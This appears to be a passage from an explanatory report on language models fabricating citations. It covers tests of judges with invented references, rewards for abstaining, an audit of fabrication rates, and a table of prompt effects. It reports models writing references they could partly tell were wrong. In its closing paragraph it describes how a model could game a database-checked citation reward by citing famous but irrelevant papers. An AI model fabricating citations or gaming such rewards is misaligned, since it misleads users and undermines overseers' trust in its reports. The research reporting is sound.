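Researchers can test citations in the same way. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested whether invented book references would sway a judge. A language model wrote the references, giving each a random surname, year and page number. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) pairs real and false citations with both true and false claims, to distinguish a preference for any citation from a preference for real ones. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which both human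 and model judges were prone to biases.

### Rewards for declining

If scoring encourages guessing, rewarding a model for declining to answer should make it guess less. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" earns $r$. The model then gets the highest expected score by declining whenever its chance of being right is below $r$. A reward of 0.3 therefore discourages only guesses with less than a 30% chance of being right, while a reward of 0.95 would encourage the model to decline almost every question.

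*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for abstaining to reinforcement learning with automatic marking. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Careful training on examples of abstention beforehand also helped models recognise when to decline. The experiments included mathematics problems, whose answers a program can mark. References are harder to mark because an obscure paper may be missing from the databases.

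In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the lowest fabrication rates and also gave far fewer citations per answer than the other models. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have tuned them to cite only when confident, but the audit can't confirm this.

A change to the prompt can also have a large effect without any training. These are Naboulsi's results for base and post-trained models combined:

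| Share of answers with a fabricated citation | Question alone | With a note that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation |
|---|---|---|
| Known-real | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Obscure-but-real | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| Unanswerable | 55.0% | 13.9% |

The note reduced fabrication by about three-quarters on the obscure and unanswerable questions, but by less than a third on well-known works. This suggests the models could partly identify the citations they were likely to get wrong, but wrote them anyway without the note. The effect varied widely between checkpoints, and the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%, so the models probably withheld some correct references too. Naboulsi cites a study by Ren and colleagues in which prompts that allowed abstention raised frontier models' abstention rate on difficult science problems from 0% to 27.3%.

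Developers could also reward a model only for citations that a program finds in a database. This would remove the incentive to invent papers, but a model could still earn the reward by citing famous papers that have little to do with the claim. To prevent that, the reward would also have to depend on whether the source supports it, which is much harder to check automatically.
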